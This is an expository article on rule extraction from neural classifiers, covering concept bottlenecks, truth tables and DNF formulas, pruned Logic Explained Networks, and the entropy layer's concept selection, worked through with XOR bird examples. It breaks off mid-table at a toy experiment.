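# Extracting short logical rules from neural classifiers by entropy-based concept selection

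## Concepts, truth tables and rules: the background

Rule extraction is a branch of explainable machine learning. It describes the behaviour of a trained neural network in logical formulas that a person can read and check, such as "the patient recovers if she is under 60 and has no history of stroke". The networks are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs such as patient records or photographs into classes such as survival and death, or different bird species. They use thousands or millions of numerical weights to do this, and no single weight means much to a reader.

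In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) proposed what is now the best-known method for extracting logical rules from classifiers whose inputs already have names, such as "has a black bill" or "history of stroke". Training pushes the network to rely on only a few of these inputs, so that a short formula can describe what it does.

Most explanation methods produce a score for each input rather than a logical rule. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the best known, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions near one example and reads off that model's weights. SHAP removes features in turn and computes how much each contributed. Both methods show which inputs mattered and by how much, but not how the network combined them.

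Suppose an invented bird species has two distinguishing features, a black bill and a crest. One classifier assigns a bird to the species if it has both features. A second requires at least one. A third requires exactly one, a condition logicians call exclusive OR, or XOR. The two features are interchangeable in all three classifiers, so a ranking by importance always ties them, and someone who has only the ranking cannot tell which classifier it came from.

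### Concept-based classifiers

Importance scores are also hard to interpret when the input is an image, because the features are pixel intensities and knowing that pixel 4,071 was important doesn't help a person understand the classification. Concepts are meant to solve this problem. A concept is a named property that a person can understand, and the classifier receives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. With k concepts, every example is a point in the space C = [0,1]^k, and a concept-based classifier is a function f: C → Y from these points to classes.

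A table of medical measurements may only need each column rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Pixels need a second network, the concept predictor g: X → C, which turns the raw input x into concept scores (Barbiero and colleagues call it a "concept decoder"). The full prediction is then f(g(x)).

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to build this arrangement from any ordinary network. They resize one layer to k units and add a penalty for each unit that strays from the human annotation of its concept. Every prediction must then pass through the k scores, hence "bottleneck". Systems for recognising faces and animals had already used the idea in 2009, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels later overtook them in accuracy.

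Koh and colleagues found that most of that gap had closed. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, their best bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than a standard network (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model that learned f and g jointly misclassified 19.9%, and one that learned f from the true concepts, separately from g, misclassified 24.0%.

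The bottleneck also lets a user intervene. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that score and see whether the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this is an intervention on the model, not on the knee, so a changed prediction does not show that the concept causes arthritis. Swelling, for example, may predict arthritis well without causing it.

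So a bottleneck determines which concepts a prediction can depend on, but it does not show how f combines them. In the x-ray model, f was itself a neural network with three layers, and its weights do little to help a reader understand the prediction. Logical formulas are supposed to describe this step from concepts to class.

### XOR as a formula

Concept scores are fractions, but logical rules need values that are true or false, so the first step is to round the scores and the network's output. A value of 0.5 or more becomes 1 (true), and a lower value becomes 0 (false). In an XOR example from Ciravegna and colleagues, the scores (0.2, 0.7) become (0, 1) and the scores (0.6, 0.3) become (1, 0). A network that has learned XOR outputs 1 for both.

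Three operators then suffice. NOT, written ¬, turns true into false and false into true. AND, written ∧, gives true when both its parts are true. OR, written ∨, gives true when at least one part is, so it includes the case that XOR leaves out. A truth table lists every combination of inputs together with the output. For the invented bird species it has four rows:

| black bill | crest | member of the species | the row as a conjunction |
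|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¬bill ∧ ¬crest |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¬bill ∧ crest |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | bill ∧ ¬crest |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | bill ∧ crest |

The entries in the last column are minterms. A minterm is one row of the table written as an AND of all the concepts, with a NOT in front of each concept whose value is 0. To get a formula for the class, one takes the minterms of the rows with output 1 and joins them by OR:

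(¬bill ∧ crest) ∨ (bill ∧ ¬crest)

A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The extraction methods rely on DNF because the same mechanical procedure converts any truth table with at least one 1 in its output column into it. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) use XOR to demonstrate the software library that accompanies this line of work. In *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, they train a small network on the four rows and get back the same formula with different names.

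To turn the formula into a statement about the class, we need the quantifier ∀, which means "for all". The statement "∀c: member(c) ↔ (¬bill(c) ∧ crest(c)) ∨ (bill(c) ∧ ¬crest(c))" means that any example c belongs to the species if, and only if, it satisfies the formula. Weaker statements use a one-way arrow and mean either only that every member satisfies the formula or only that everything that satisfies the formula is a member. Ciravegna and colleagues can train networks for all three kinds of statement, and their experiments concentrate on the two-way version.

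"For all" is a strong claim to draw from finite data. Ciravegna and colleagues explicitly assume that the formula also holds for combinations of concepts that nobody has observed. In the formulas of Barbiero and colleagues, the other side of the arrow is the network's own rounded output, which can be wrong about the bird.

Truth tables quickly become too large to be practical as concepts are added. Two concepts give four rows, ten give 1,024, and the 112 bird concepts of Koh and colleagues give more than 10^33, with 112 terms in every minterm. The formula (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose" because the value of "person" makes no difference. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds such reductions systematically, but it cannot shorten XOR, where both concepts matter in every row. A readable formula therefore requires a network that depends on few concepts.

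### Entropy, a measure of spread

To train a network towards few concepts, one needs a number that is low when the network concentrates on a handful of them and high when it spreads its attention over all. Shannon entropy is such a number. Let α₁, …, αₖ be weights that are never negative and add up to 1, one for each concept. Their entropy is

H(α) = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + αₖ log αₖ)

where a weight of 0 contributes nothing. The formula comes from information theory, where the weights are probabilities and −log p measures how uncertain an outcome of probability p is. The lecture notes *Information&Entropy* derive the logarithm from a few conditions, chiefly that the measure is continuous and never negative and that the uncertainties of independent events add up. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes.

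The entropy H is smallest when one concept has all the weight, which gives H = −1 · log 1 = 0. It is largest when all k concepts share the weight equally. Each then has weight 1/k, and H = log k. With four concepts and logarithms to base 2, the equal split gives 2, an even split between two of them gives 1, and the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.36.

Lowering entropy can reduce accuracy, as XOR shows. At entropy 0 only one concept remains, and a rule that uses only the bill cannot identify the birds with exactly one of the two features. If the four combinations of features are equally common, such a rule is right half the time. Any method that penalises entropy, such as the entropy layer of Barbiero and colleagues, therefore has to balance the penalty against accuracy.

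### Rules that are the model, and rules extracted from one

Some classifiers consist of rules. Whoever follows the rules by hand has computed the prediction, and the two cannot come apart. An extracted rule has a different standing, because the network goes on making the predictions and the rule is a second object beside it, which may or may not give the same answers. (The share of cases in which it does is its fidelity.)

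Barbiero and colleagues call their networks explainable by design because the entropy penalty acts during training, but the formula still has to be extracted from the network. Ciravegna and colleagues write that explanations from an interpretable-by-design network will match its predictions perfectly. Rounding alone is a reason to doubt this. A network that computes |c₁ − c₂| matches XOR exactly on the four rows of the truth table. For the scores (0.9, 0.1) it outputs 0.8, which rounds to 1, and for (0.6, 0.3) it outputs 0.3, which rounds to 0. Both pairs of scores round to the same row, (1, 0), so no formula over rounded concepts can match the network's rounded output for both.

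Decision trees, the most familiar models made of rules, are flow charts of tests. A standard learning algorithm, such as CART, C4.5 or C5.0, finds the single test that best separates the classes, uses it to split the data, and repeats this within each part until a part contains one class or is too small to split. Pruning then removes branches that contribute little. Each path from the top to a leaf is an AND of tests, and the OR of all paths that end in the same class is a DNF formula.

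The search for a decision tree is greedy, meaning it takes the best test at each step and never revisits the choice. This causes trouble with XOR, because testing the bill alone leaves both halves of the data evenly mixed and so looks worthless, although testing the crest next would separate the classes. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, found this problem with finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the task is to recognise the eight ways X can win. A tree can do this without error, but C5.0 reached 94% accuracy and CART 90%. Trees are also known for changing completely after small changes in the training data.

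Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoid the greedy search. Each list is a chain of the form "if … else if … else", with a probability at each step. The procedure first mines the data for all conditions that are short enough and hold often enough. In the paper's main application, on strokes, these were conditions with at most two features that held for at least 10% of patients. The procedure then searches for a good ordered selection of these conditions using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that moves, adds or removes one rule at a time. A prior distribution favours lists with few rules and few conditions per rule, and the likelihood favours lists that fit the data.

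The published list for 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation has seven lines. The first, "if hemiplegia and age > 60", gives a stroke risk of 58.9% within a year. The list's area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random stroke patient above a random patient without stroke, averaged 0.756 over five splits of the data. The figure was 0.721 for the CHADS₂ score that doctors used, 0.704 for both tree algorithms, and 0.774 for a random forest, which can't be read as a rule.

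A list of this kind is short partly because it uses "else". The sixth line, "age ≤ 70", gives a risk of 4.6%, but only for patients who match none of the five lines above it. A standalone formula for that line would also have to negate the conditions in all five.

DeepRED belongs to the other group, the extractors. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an earlier algorithm, CRED, from networks with one hidden layer to networks with many. It first uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the values of the last hidden layer. This gives rules with terms such as "h₂ > 0.5", where h₂ is the value of a hidden unit. The algorithm then grows a new tree to predict each term from the layer before, and repeats this back to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another layer by layer, deleting contradictions and redundant terms, until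 they refer only to the inputs.

Rule extraction can work better when the extractor has access to the network's hidden units. Zilke and colleagues built a network for XOR on eight inputs, where the output is 1 for an odd number of 1s, and gave their extractor, DeepRED, 150 of the 256 possible examples. Its rules matched the network on every unseen case. A C4.5 tree that had only the inputs and the network's outputs never did better than chance. An example in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which also grows trees on hidden units, suggests why. For a network trained on XOR, C5.0 needs one threshold on one hidden unit to produce a rule for each class, because the network has already combined the inputs in a way that a greedy search on them misses.

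Extracting rules this way can take a lot of computation, and the rules can be long. About 46% of the DeepRED runs produced no result because they exceeded 10,000 MB of memory or 24 hours. According to the survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a successor, REM-D, replaces C4.5 with C5.0 and merges rules as soon as it has them. REM-D scales better in practice, but *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) attributes an exponential running time in both algorithms to the substitution of rules term by term. The shortest correct formula for the eight-input XOR in disjunctive normal form has 128 conjunctions of eight terms each, or 1,024 terms in all.

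## Shortening rules by pruning: the ψ, μ and ReLU networks

DeepRED works on finished networks of any size. From 2020, a group around Marco Gori at the universities of Florence and Siena instead pruned the network first, so that each neuron was simple enough to translate into logic. Pruning means deleting connections, usually those with the smallest weights, and then training further so that the remaining weights can adjust.

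*A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first version, the ψ network, which sat on top of a separate classifier. For a handwritten digit, the classifier gave a score between 0 and 1 to each of twelve classes: the ten digits, "even" and "odd". The ψ network took these scores as its input concepts, and each of its outputs stood for one rule about how the classes relate.

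Nobody told the ψ network which rules to find. Its training maximised the mutual information between class scores and rules, which favours solutions where each image activates exactly one rule and all rules are active equally often. (Entropy appears in this objective too, but it measures the spread over rules, not over concepts as in the entropy layer.)

A second paper, *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2020), made the rules more useful by letting the user choose a class to explain. A ψ network was trained to reproduce the classifier's score for that class from its scores for all the others. The chosen class's own score was set to 0 in the input so that the network could not copy it. Ciravegna's doctoral thesis, *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (2022), credits Gori with the idea of the auxiliary network and the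 insight that such a network could also explain its own predictions. That insight led to the later designs, in which the classifier and the explained network are the same.

### A truth table for every neuron

Each neuron in a ψ network adds a constant (the bias) to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) to the total z. The result lies between 0 and 1, so it can be rounded to a truth value, as a concept score can. A neuron with q inputs then has a truth table of 2^q rows, which one fills in by giving the neuron every combination of zeros and ones and rounding its output. The table converts into a DNF formula, and substituting the formulas of earlier neurons into those of later ones gives a formula for the whole network in terms of its input concepts.

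This only works if q is small, since nine inputs already give a truth table with 512 rows. The ψ network therefore needs node-level pruning, which limits the number of inputs to each neuron. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) suggests keeping between two and nine.

To prepare the networks for pruning, training adds an L1 penalty to the loss. This penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes every non-zero weight toward zero with the same strength λ, however small the weight is. A penalty on squared weights would weaken as a weight shrank, so it would leave many small weights instead of zeros.

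After training, the procedure in the second 2020 paper removes each neuron's weakest connection, trains for a few more epochs (passes through the data), and repeats both steps until each neuron has q inputs. The paper's experiments used q = 2. In the first paper, Ciravegna and colleagues reduce a neuron's table further by keeping only the rows that occur when the network processes the training data.

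The formula can depend on the rounding threshold. An example network in the second paper has a neuron with two inputs, a and b. Its output is 0.0 when both are 0, 0.8 when only b is 1, 0.6 when only a is 1, and 1.0 when both are 1. Ciravegna and colleagues round to the nearest whole number, which makes the neuron a ∨ b. The first paper used a threshold of 0.75, which turns the 0.6 into 0 and reduces the neuron to b. One of the network's outputs is the negation of this neuron, so its formula would change from "neither a nor b" to "not b" even though the weights are the same.

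### XOR through two hidden neurons

A single neuron of this kind cannot compute XOR. Take the invented bird species that has either a black bill or a crest but not both, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two concepts and b the bias. A sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum inside it is positive, so the neuron would need

- b < 0, to reject a bird with neither feature,
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, to accept a bird with exactly one, and
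- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, to reject a bird with both.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, and so w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, which contradicts the last condition.

Two hidden neurons solve the problem. With weights chosen here for illustration, let

h₁ = σ(10·bill − 10·crest − 5)

h₂ = σ(−10·bill + 10·crest − 5)

y = σ(10·h₁ + 10·h₂ − 5)

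where y is the network's output. The four kinds of bird then give these values:

| black bill | crest | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After rounding, h₁ is true only for a bird with a black bill and no crest, so h₁ = bill ∧ ¬crest. Likewise h₂ = ¬bill ∧ crest. The output neuron is true when at least one of the two is true, so y = h₁ ∨ h₂, and substitution gives

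y = (bill ∧ ¬crest) ∨ (¬bill ∧ crest)

which is the XOR formula. No bird makes h₁ and h₂ true together, so that row of the output neuron's table never occurs. Leaving it out gives (h₁ ∧ ¬h₂) ∨ (¬h₁ ∧ h₂), which reduces to the same formula after substitution.

The translation works well here because the hidden values are all close to 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a neuron with the same weights as y receives 0.4 from each of two inputs. The network computes σ(4 + 4 − 5), or about 0.95, which counts as true. The truth table rounds both inputs to 0 and gives false. A deeper network has more places where this can happen, and an error in one layer carries over into the formulas of the next.

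### What the 2020 rules looked like, and what pruning cost

The digit experiment shows that rules are easier to read when each neuron has few inputs. With two inputs per neuron, Ciravegna and colleagues obtained rules such as "Nine ∧ ¬Even" for one group of images. With six, they obtained a rule for the even digits, "Even ∧ ¬Odd ∧ ¬One ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Nine ∧ (Eight ∨ ¬Eight)", whose last part adds nothing because it is always true.

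When the user chose the class, the rules came closer to definitions. On photographs of objects and their parts, the second paper lists "Horse ↔ (Hoof ∧ Ear) ∨ (Hoof ∧ Neck)" and "Bird ↔ Beak ∧ ¬Horn". On portraits of celebrities, one rule for "Bald" was "¬BlackHair ∧ ¬BrownHair ∧ ¬StraightHair ∧ ¬WavyHair", which someone with curly grey hair would also satisfy. Both papers print only a selection of rules, and neither measures how often the formulas agree with the networks they came from.

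The ψ network improved accuracy in these experiments, because the classifier underneath kept all its connections and the learned rules let it learn from unlabelled images. With one labelled image per class, the share of digits with all twelve outputs correct rose from 31.7% to 46.5%. With 100 per class, it rose only from 84.5% to 86.7%.

When the ψ network has to be the classifier, however, as in the 2021 work, pruning acts on the connections that make the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues write in the paper on their software library that the ψ network's efficiency and classification performance are "still quite limited due to the extreme pruning strategy".

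If every neuron keeps two inputs, a network without hidden layers can use at most two concepts for each output. One hidden layer raises this to four, and two hidden layers to eight. The rule that a digit is even if it is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 has five concepts, so it needs at least two hidden layers, although a single neuron with five inputs could compute it. The first 2020 paper already warned that a small number of inputs could prevent the network from learning global rules, such as an OR over all classes, and suggested stacking layers as the remedy.

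Stacking sigmoid layers, however, can make a network harder to train. Neural networks learn by passing an error signal backwards through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies the signal by its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is never more than 0.25. Ciravegna names the saturation of sigmoids as a main cause of vanishing gradients, where the signal becomes too weak for the early layers to learn. This is especially a problem for a ψ network because its truth tables are most reliable when its neurons output values near 0 or 1, but at an output of 0.99 the slope is only about 0.01.

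### The μ network: pruning only the input concepts

The two looser designs in *Logic Explained Networks* do not require every neuron to have a formula. The μ network uses network-level pruning, which removes whole concepts from the input but does not prune the hidden layers. Those layers can have any number of connections and do not have to use sigmoids.

To decide which concepts to remove, one looks at the weights that lead from each concept into the first layer. For concept j, let wⱼ be the list of these weights. Its L2 norm, ‖wⱼ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by the largest norm among all concepts gives a scaled norm between 0 and 1:

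sⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ / maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

The network keeps the concepts whose scaled norm is at least 0.5. If four concepts have norms of 2.0, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1, their scaled norms are 1, 0.8, 0.35 and 0.05, so the network keeps only the first two. An L1 penalty during training again helps separate the concepts the network needs from the rest.

The formula then comes from one truth table for the whole network. Its rows are the combinations of surviving concepts that occur in the data, each with the class that the network predicts. XOR therefore needs no formulas for h₁ and h₂, only the observation that the network accepts birds with exactly one feature and rejects the others. The method never rounds hidden values, so it avoids the errors that can build up inside a ψ network. It still rounds the scores of the input concepts, so the disagreements caused by that rounding remain.

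The trade-off is that the μ network's formula describes only its inputs and outputs, not how the network computes the prediction internally. The selection is also the same for every example, so a concept that matters for only a few unusual patients must be kept or removed for all patients. The norm is an imperfect guide to importance because it covers only the first layer. A concept with small first-layer weights may still strongly affect the prediction if later layers amplify the hidden units it feeds.

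### The ReLU network: one affine map for each example

The ReLU network needs no permanent pruning. It is named after the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. This function is a common replacement for the sigmoid. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it does not weaken the error signal as a sigmoid does.

It also makes the network easy to describe near any single example. Take a network with one hidden layer, where c is the list of concept scores, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and b₁ and b₂ are their biases:

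f(c) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁c + b₁) + b₂

For a given example, some hidden units are active and the others output 0. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying by D then does exactly what the ReLU does for this example, and

f(c) = W₂D(W₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)c + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket is a fixed matrix and the second a fixed list of numbers. The whole network has become an affine map, a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. With more layers the same step applies to each of them, and the combined weights are

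Ŵ = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁W₁

where L is the number of layers. Unlike the simple model that LIME fits around an example, this map is exact. It holds for every input that activates the same hidden units, and a different map takes over when a unit switches on or off. A final sigmoid does not alter the argument, since it only rescales the result without changing which values are larger.

The combined weights show which concepts the prediction is most sensitive to near this example. Example-level pruning keeps only the concepts with the largest absolute weights in the rule, though the network still uses the others. The rule is an AND of the kept concepts, with a NOT in front of those that are false for the example. The formula for a class joins the rules of its examples with OR.

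For example, the network from the background section that computes |c₁ − c₂| can be built by adding two hidden units, ReLU(c₁ − c₂) and ReLU(c₂ − c₁). At the scores (0.9, 0.1), only the first unit is active, so the affine map is c₁ − c₂, with weights 1 and −1. Both concepts matter equally, and the rule is bill ∧ ¬crest. At (0.1, 0.9), only the second unit is active, so the weights swap signs and the rule is ¬bill ∧ crest. Combining the two rules with OR gives the XOR of bill and crest.

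This design gives up the guarantee that the concepts outside the rule have no influence. Suppose the affine map for some class is

c₁ + 0.4c₂ + 0.4c₃ + 0.4c₄ − 1.1

and a positive value means that an example belongs to the class. An example where only c₁ and c₂ are true gets 0.3, so it belongs. If the rule keeps concepts with at least half the largest weight, it consists of c₁ alone. But an example where only c₁ is true gets −0.1, and the network rejects it although it satisfies the rule. A μ network that had removed the other three concepts could not make this distinction at all, so its rule would be more honest about the model, and the model might be less accurate.

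The class formula can also become long, because different examples may activate different hidden units and so keep different concepts. Other rule-based methods share this design's preference for explaining single examples. According to *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025), recent ones have generally moved towards individual examples because older global methods often approximated the network badly and scaled poorly with its depth. The paper proposes its own method, NeuroLogic, to return to global rules.

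### The three designs compared

When Ciravegna and colleagues tested the three designs as classifiers, the ψ network's model accuracy was close to that of the other two. But its formulas were much worse than the others' at predicting the true class (explanation accuracy). They also had far lower fidelity, meaning they often disagreed with the network they were supposed to explain.

This result is surprising because the ψ network is the only design in which every neuron has a readable formula. It also suggests that extreme pruning is only part of the problem. Losing connections could make the network predict badly, but the formula would still reproduce those predictions. Low fidelity means that translating the network into a formula also introduces errors, most likely through the rounding at every neuron. The μ and ReLU networks avoid this rounding because their formulas use the prediction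 of the complete network.

In a 2023 summary of this work, Ciravegna and colleagues write that LENs can classify better than decision trees and Bayesian rule lists while giving more succinct explanations. The accuracy comparison uses the network's predictions rather than those of its extracted formulas, whereas decision trees and rule lists classify with the same rules they show the user. A doctor who applied a ψ network's formula by hand could not expect the accuracy reported for the network.

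## The entropy layer: how the network selects concepts

The entropy layer of Barbiero and colleagues is the first layer of the classifier. It computes a relevance score for every concept from the size of its own weights, and scales down the values of low-scoring concepts before passing them on. It makes this selection during training and separately for each class. The μ network also selects concepts by the size of their weights, but it does so after training and uses the same selection for every class.

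### The forward pass for one class

Take a single class, and let the layer have m outputs, or hidden units. Each concept j then has m weights, wⱼ₁ to wⱼₘ, one for each hidden unit. The layer first adds up their absolute values:

γⱼ = |wⱼ₁| + |wⱼ₂| + … + |wⱼₘ|

This sum is the L1 norm of the weights that leave concept j. (The μ network uses the L2 norm.) A concept with γⱼ = 0 has no connection to the rest of the network.

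A function called the softmax then turns the k sums into shares that are positive and add up to 1:

αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / (e^(γ₁/τ) + … + e^(γₖ/τ))

The constant τ is the temperature, which the user sets. At a very high temperature, all concepts have nearly equal shares. At a temperature close to 0, the concept with the largest γ has almost the entire share.

Multiplying the concepts by these shares directly would make the inputs tiny. With 100 equally relevant concepts, each share is 0.01, so every input would shrink to a hundredth of its size. The layer therefore divides all shares by the largest one:

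α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / maxᵢ αᵢ

The most relevant concept now has a score of exactly 1, and the others have scores between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies each concept by its score and applies an ordinary linear map to the result:

c̃ⱼ = α̃ⱼ · cⱼ

h = Wc̃ + b

Here W contains the weights from the first step, b is the list of biases, and h is the list of hidden values. A ReLU and further layers turn h into the network's output for the class.

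Suppose the invented bird species comes with four concepts, whose sums γ are 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 and 0.5. The shares and scores depend strongly on the temperature:

| concept | γ | α at τ = 0.7 | α̃ at τ = 0.7 | α at τ = 5 | α̃ at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black bill | 3.0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| crest | 2.8 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| long tail | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| spotted breast | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

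If a bird certainly has a long tail, its score for that concept is 1. The entropy layer reduces this score to 0.06 at τ = 0.7, or to 0.67 at τ = 5, before passing it to the linear map.

The weights in W affect a concept's contribution through both the score and the linear map, so small weights reduce it twice. At τ = 0.7, the long tail has an effective total weight of 1.0 × 0.06 = 0.06, compared with 3.0 for the black bill. Without the scores, the weights would be 1.0 and 3.0.

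### Which concepts enter the rule

Writing a formula requires a definite list of concepts, but the scores α̃ⱼ are continuous. Barbiero and colleagues therefore keep concept j if α̃ⱼ ≥ 0.5 and leave it out otherwise. They call the resulting list of ones and zeros a mask. They also use the 0.5 threshold to round the concept scores to true or false.

This condition has a simple form in terms of the weights. All shares have the same denominator, so it cancels when the layer divides by the largest share:

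α̃ⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / e^(γ_max/τ) = e^(−(γ_max − γⱼ)/τ)

Here γ_max is the largest of the sums. The score is at least 1/2 exactly when the exponent is at least −ln 2, and multiplying by −τ gives

γ_max − γⱼ ≤ τ ln 2

The network keeps a concept if its sum is within τ ln 2 of the largest sum. At τ = 0.7, this margin is about 0.49. The sums for the four concepts in the example are 0, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.5 below the largest, so the network keeps only the bill and the crest. At τ = 5, the margin is about 3.47, and the network keeps all four.

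The leading concept always passes, so the mask is never empty. All k concepts can also pass, as the example at τ = 5 shows, although Barbiero and colleagues write that the mask leaves fewer than k.

The margin is a fixed difference, so the selection can change when the weights grow. If training triples all the weights in the example, the gaps become 0.6, 6.0 and 7.5. At τ = 0.7 the crest then drops out of the rule, and at τ = 5 only the bill and the crest remain. Tripling the weights has the same effect on the entropy layer's scores as dividing the temperature by three. It would not change the selection in a μ network, which uses the ratio of each norm to the largest.

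A given temperature therefore does not determine how many concepts the network selects. Larger weights alone can sharpen the selection, although Barbiero and colleagues counteract this with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The width of the layer also matters, because γ is a sum over hidden units. With 10 units, a margin of 0.49 means an average difference of only 0.05 per weight.

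Barbiero and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for data on intensive care patients and birds, and 5 for data on political regimes and digits. The margin at 5 is about seven times the margin at 0.7. The default in their software is 0.6, according to the *Logic layers* page of the PyTorch, Explain! documentation.

The temperature τ also affects the predictions, because the scores multiply the inputs. Changing τ after training to get a shorter rule therefore changes the classifier as well. The threshold of 0.5 in the mask affects only the rule.

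### The loss, and why each class has its own head

During training, the network minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (H(α¹) + H(α²) + … + H(αʳ))

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of error for classifiers. For one example it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is 0 when p = 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when p = 1/2. The second term is the sum, over all r classes, of the entropy of αⁱ, the list of shares for class i. The constant λ sets the weight of entropy relative to error.

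XOR shows the size of this trade-off. A network for the invented species that relies equally on the bill and the crest can bring its cross-entropy close to 0, and the entropy of its shares is ln 2. With the bill alone, the entropy is 0, but the network can only guess, so its cross-entropy is ln 2. Removing the crest lowers the entropy penalty by λ ln 2 and raises the cross-entropy by ln 2, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is greater than 1.

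In the four main experiments, Barbiero and colleagues set λ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. At such values the penalty mainly favours solutions with few concepts among those that fit the data about equally well. It can remove a concept only if the network predicts almost equally well without it, which may be why accuracy on political regimes hardly changed when they varied λ by a factor of a thousand.

The loss contains one entropy per class because each class has its own entropy layer, which Barbiero and colleagues call a head. Suppose one class depends on the concepts x₁ and x₂ and another on x₃ and x₄. A shared layer would have only one list of scores, so it would have to keep all four concepts for both classes. With separate heads, each formula needs only two. The difference grows with the number of classes. Among 200 bird species, almost any visible feature helps to recognise some species, so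 a shared layer could drop almost no concepts.

Giving each class its own head makes the first layer larger. With 200 species, 108 concepts and 10 hidden units per head, the heads have a total of 216,000 weights, compared with 1,080 in a single shared layer. The later layers don't have to grow with the number of classes, because the classes can share them.

The heads for opposite classes, such as "recovers" and "does not recover", select their concepts independently, so one class's formula need not be the negation of the other's. A patient may therefore satisfy both formulas or neither.

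### Why penalise entropy rather than weight size?

The ψ, μ and ReLU networks all use an L1 penalty. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that an L1 penalty on γ could have a similar effect to the entropy penalty. The two penalties can still lead the network to select different concepts because their gradients differ.

L1 lowers all the sums γⱼ at the same rate. The entropy layer's scores depend only on the differences between these sums, so L1 alone doesn't change the scores. It can create a gap only indirectly, when the error term keeps the weights of useful concepts from shrinking while the weights of concepts that don't reduce the error shrink.

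The entropy penalty acts on the differences themselves. Differentiating H with respect to γⱼ shows that gradient descent on the entropy changes γⱼ in proportion to

(αⱼ/τ) · (ln αⱼ + H)

This is positive if αⱼ is greater than e^(−H) and negative if it is smaller. When n concepts share the weight equally, H is ln n and e^(−H) is 1/n, so the dividing line is a kind of average share. Concepts above the line gain and concepts below it lose. In the example at τ = 0.7, the entropy is 0.87 and the line is at 0.42:

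| concept | α | push from the entropy penalty | push from L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| black bill | 0.54 | +0.20 | −1 |
| crest | 0.41 | −0.01 | −1 |
| long tail | 0.03 | −0.12 | −1 |
| spotted breast | 0.02 | −0.07 | −1 |

Both columns still need to be multiplied by λ. The entropy pushes always add up to 0, so the penalty raises some concepts and lowers others.

The table also shows a weakness of the penalty. The crest's share is just below the line, so the penalty pushes it down slightly, whether or not the class depends on the crest. If two concepts each have exactly half the weight, the penalty pushes neither, but any imbalance makes it favour the larger one. Only the error term can keep the second concept of an XOR in place.

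The same tendency appears in other fields. *Disturbance-based Discretization, Differentiable IDS Channel, and an IDS-Correcting Code for DNA-based Storage* (2024) tested a plain entropy penalty as a way to make a network's output codes more discrete. Such a penalty can push a value of 0.9 higher even when the rest of the loss would lower it. When the penalty had too much weight, the reconstruction error diverged, and the paper concludes that this approach needs careful tuning.

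*ANDRE* (2026) describes a newer system for learning logical rules that uses an entropy term for nearly the opposite purpose. The term encourages exploration and prevents the system from settling too early on an arbitrary choice of predicates, the building blocks of its rules. The entropy layer faces the same risk, because the penalty reinforces any lead a concept gains by chance early in training.

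### The toy experiment

Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on a tiny dataset with four features and two functions to learn. The class y is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and the class z is the OR of x₃ and x₄:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y | z |
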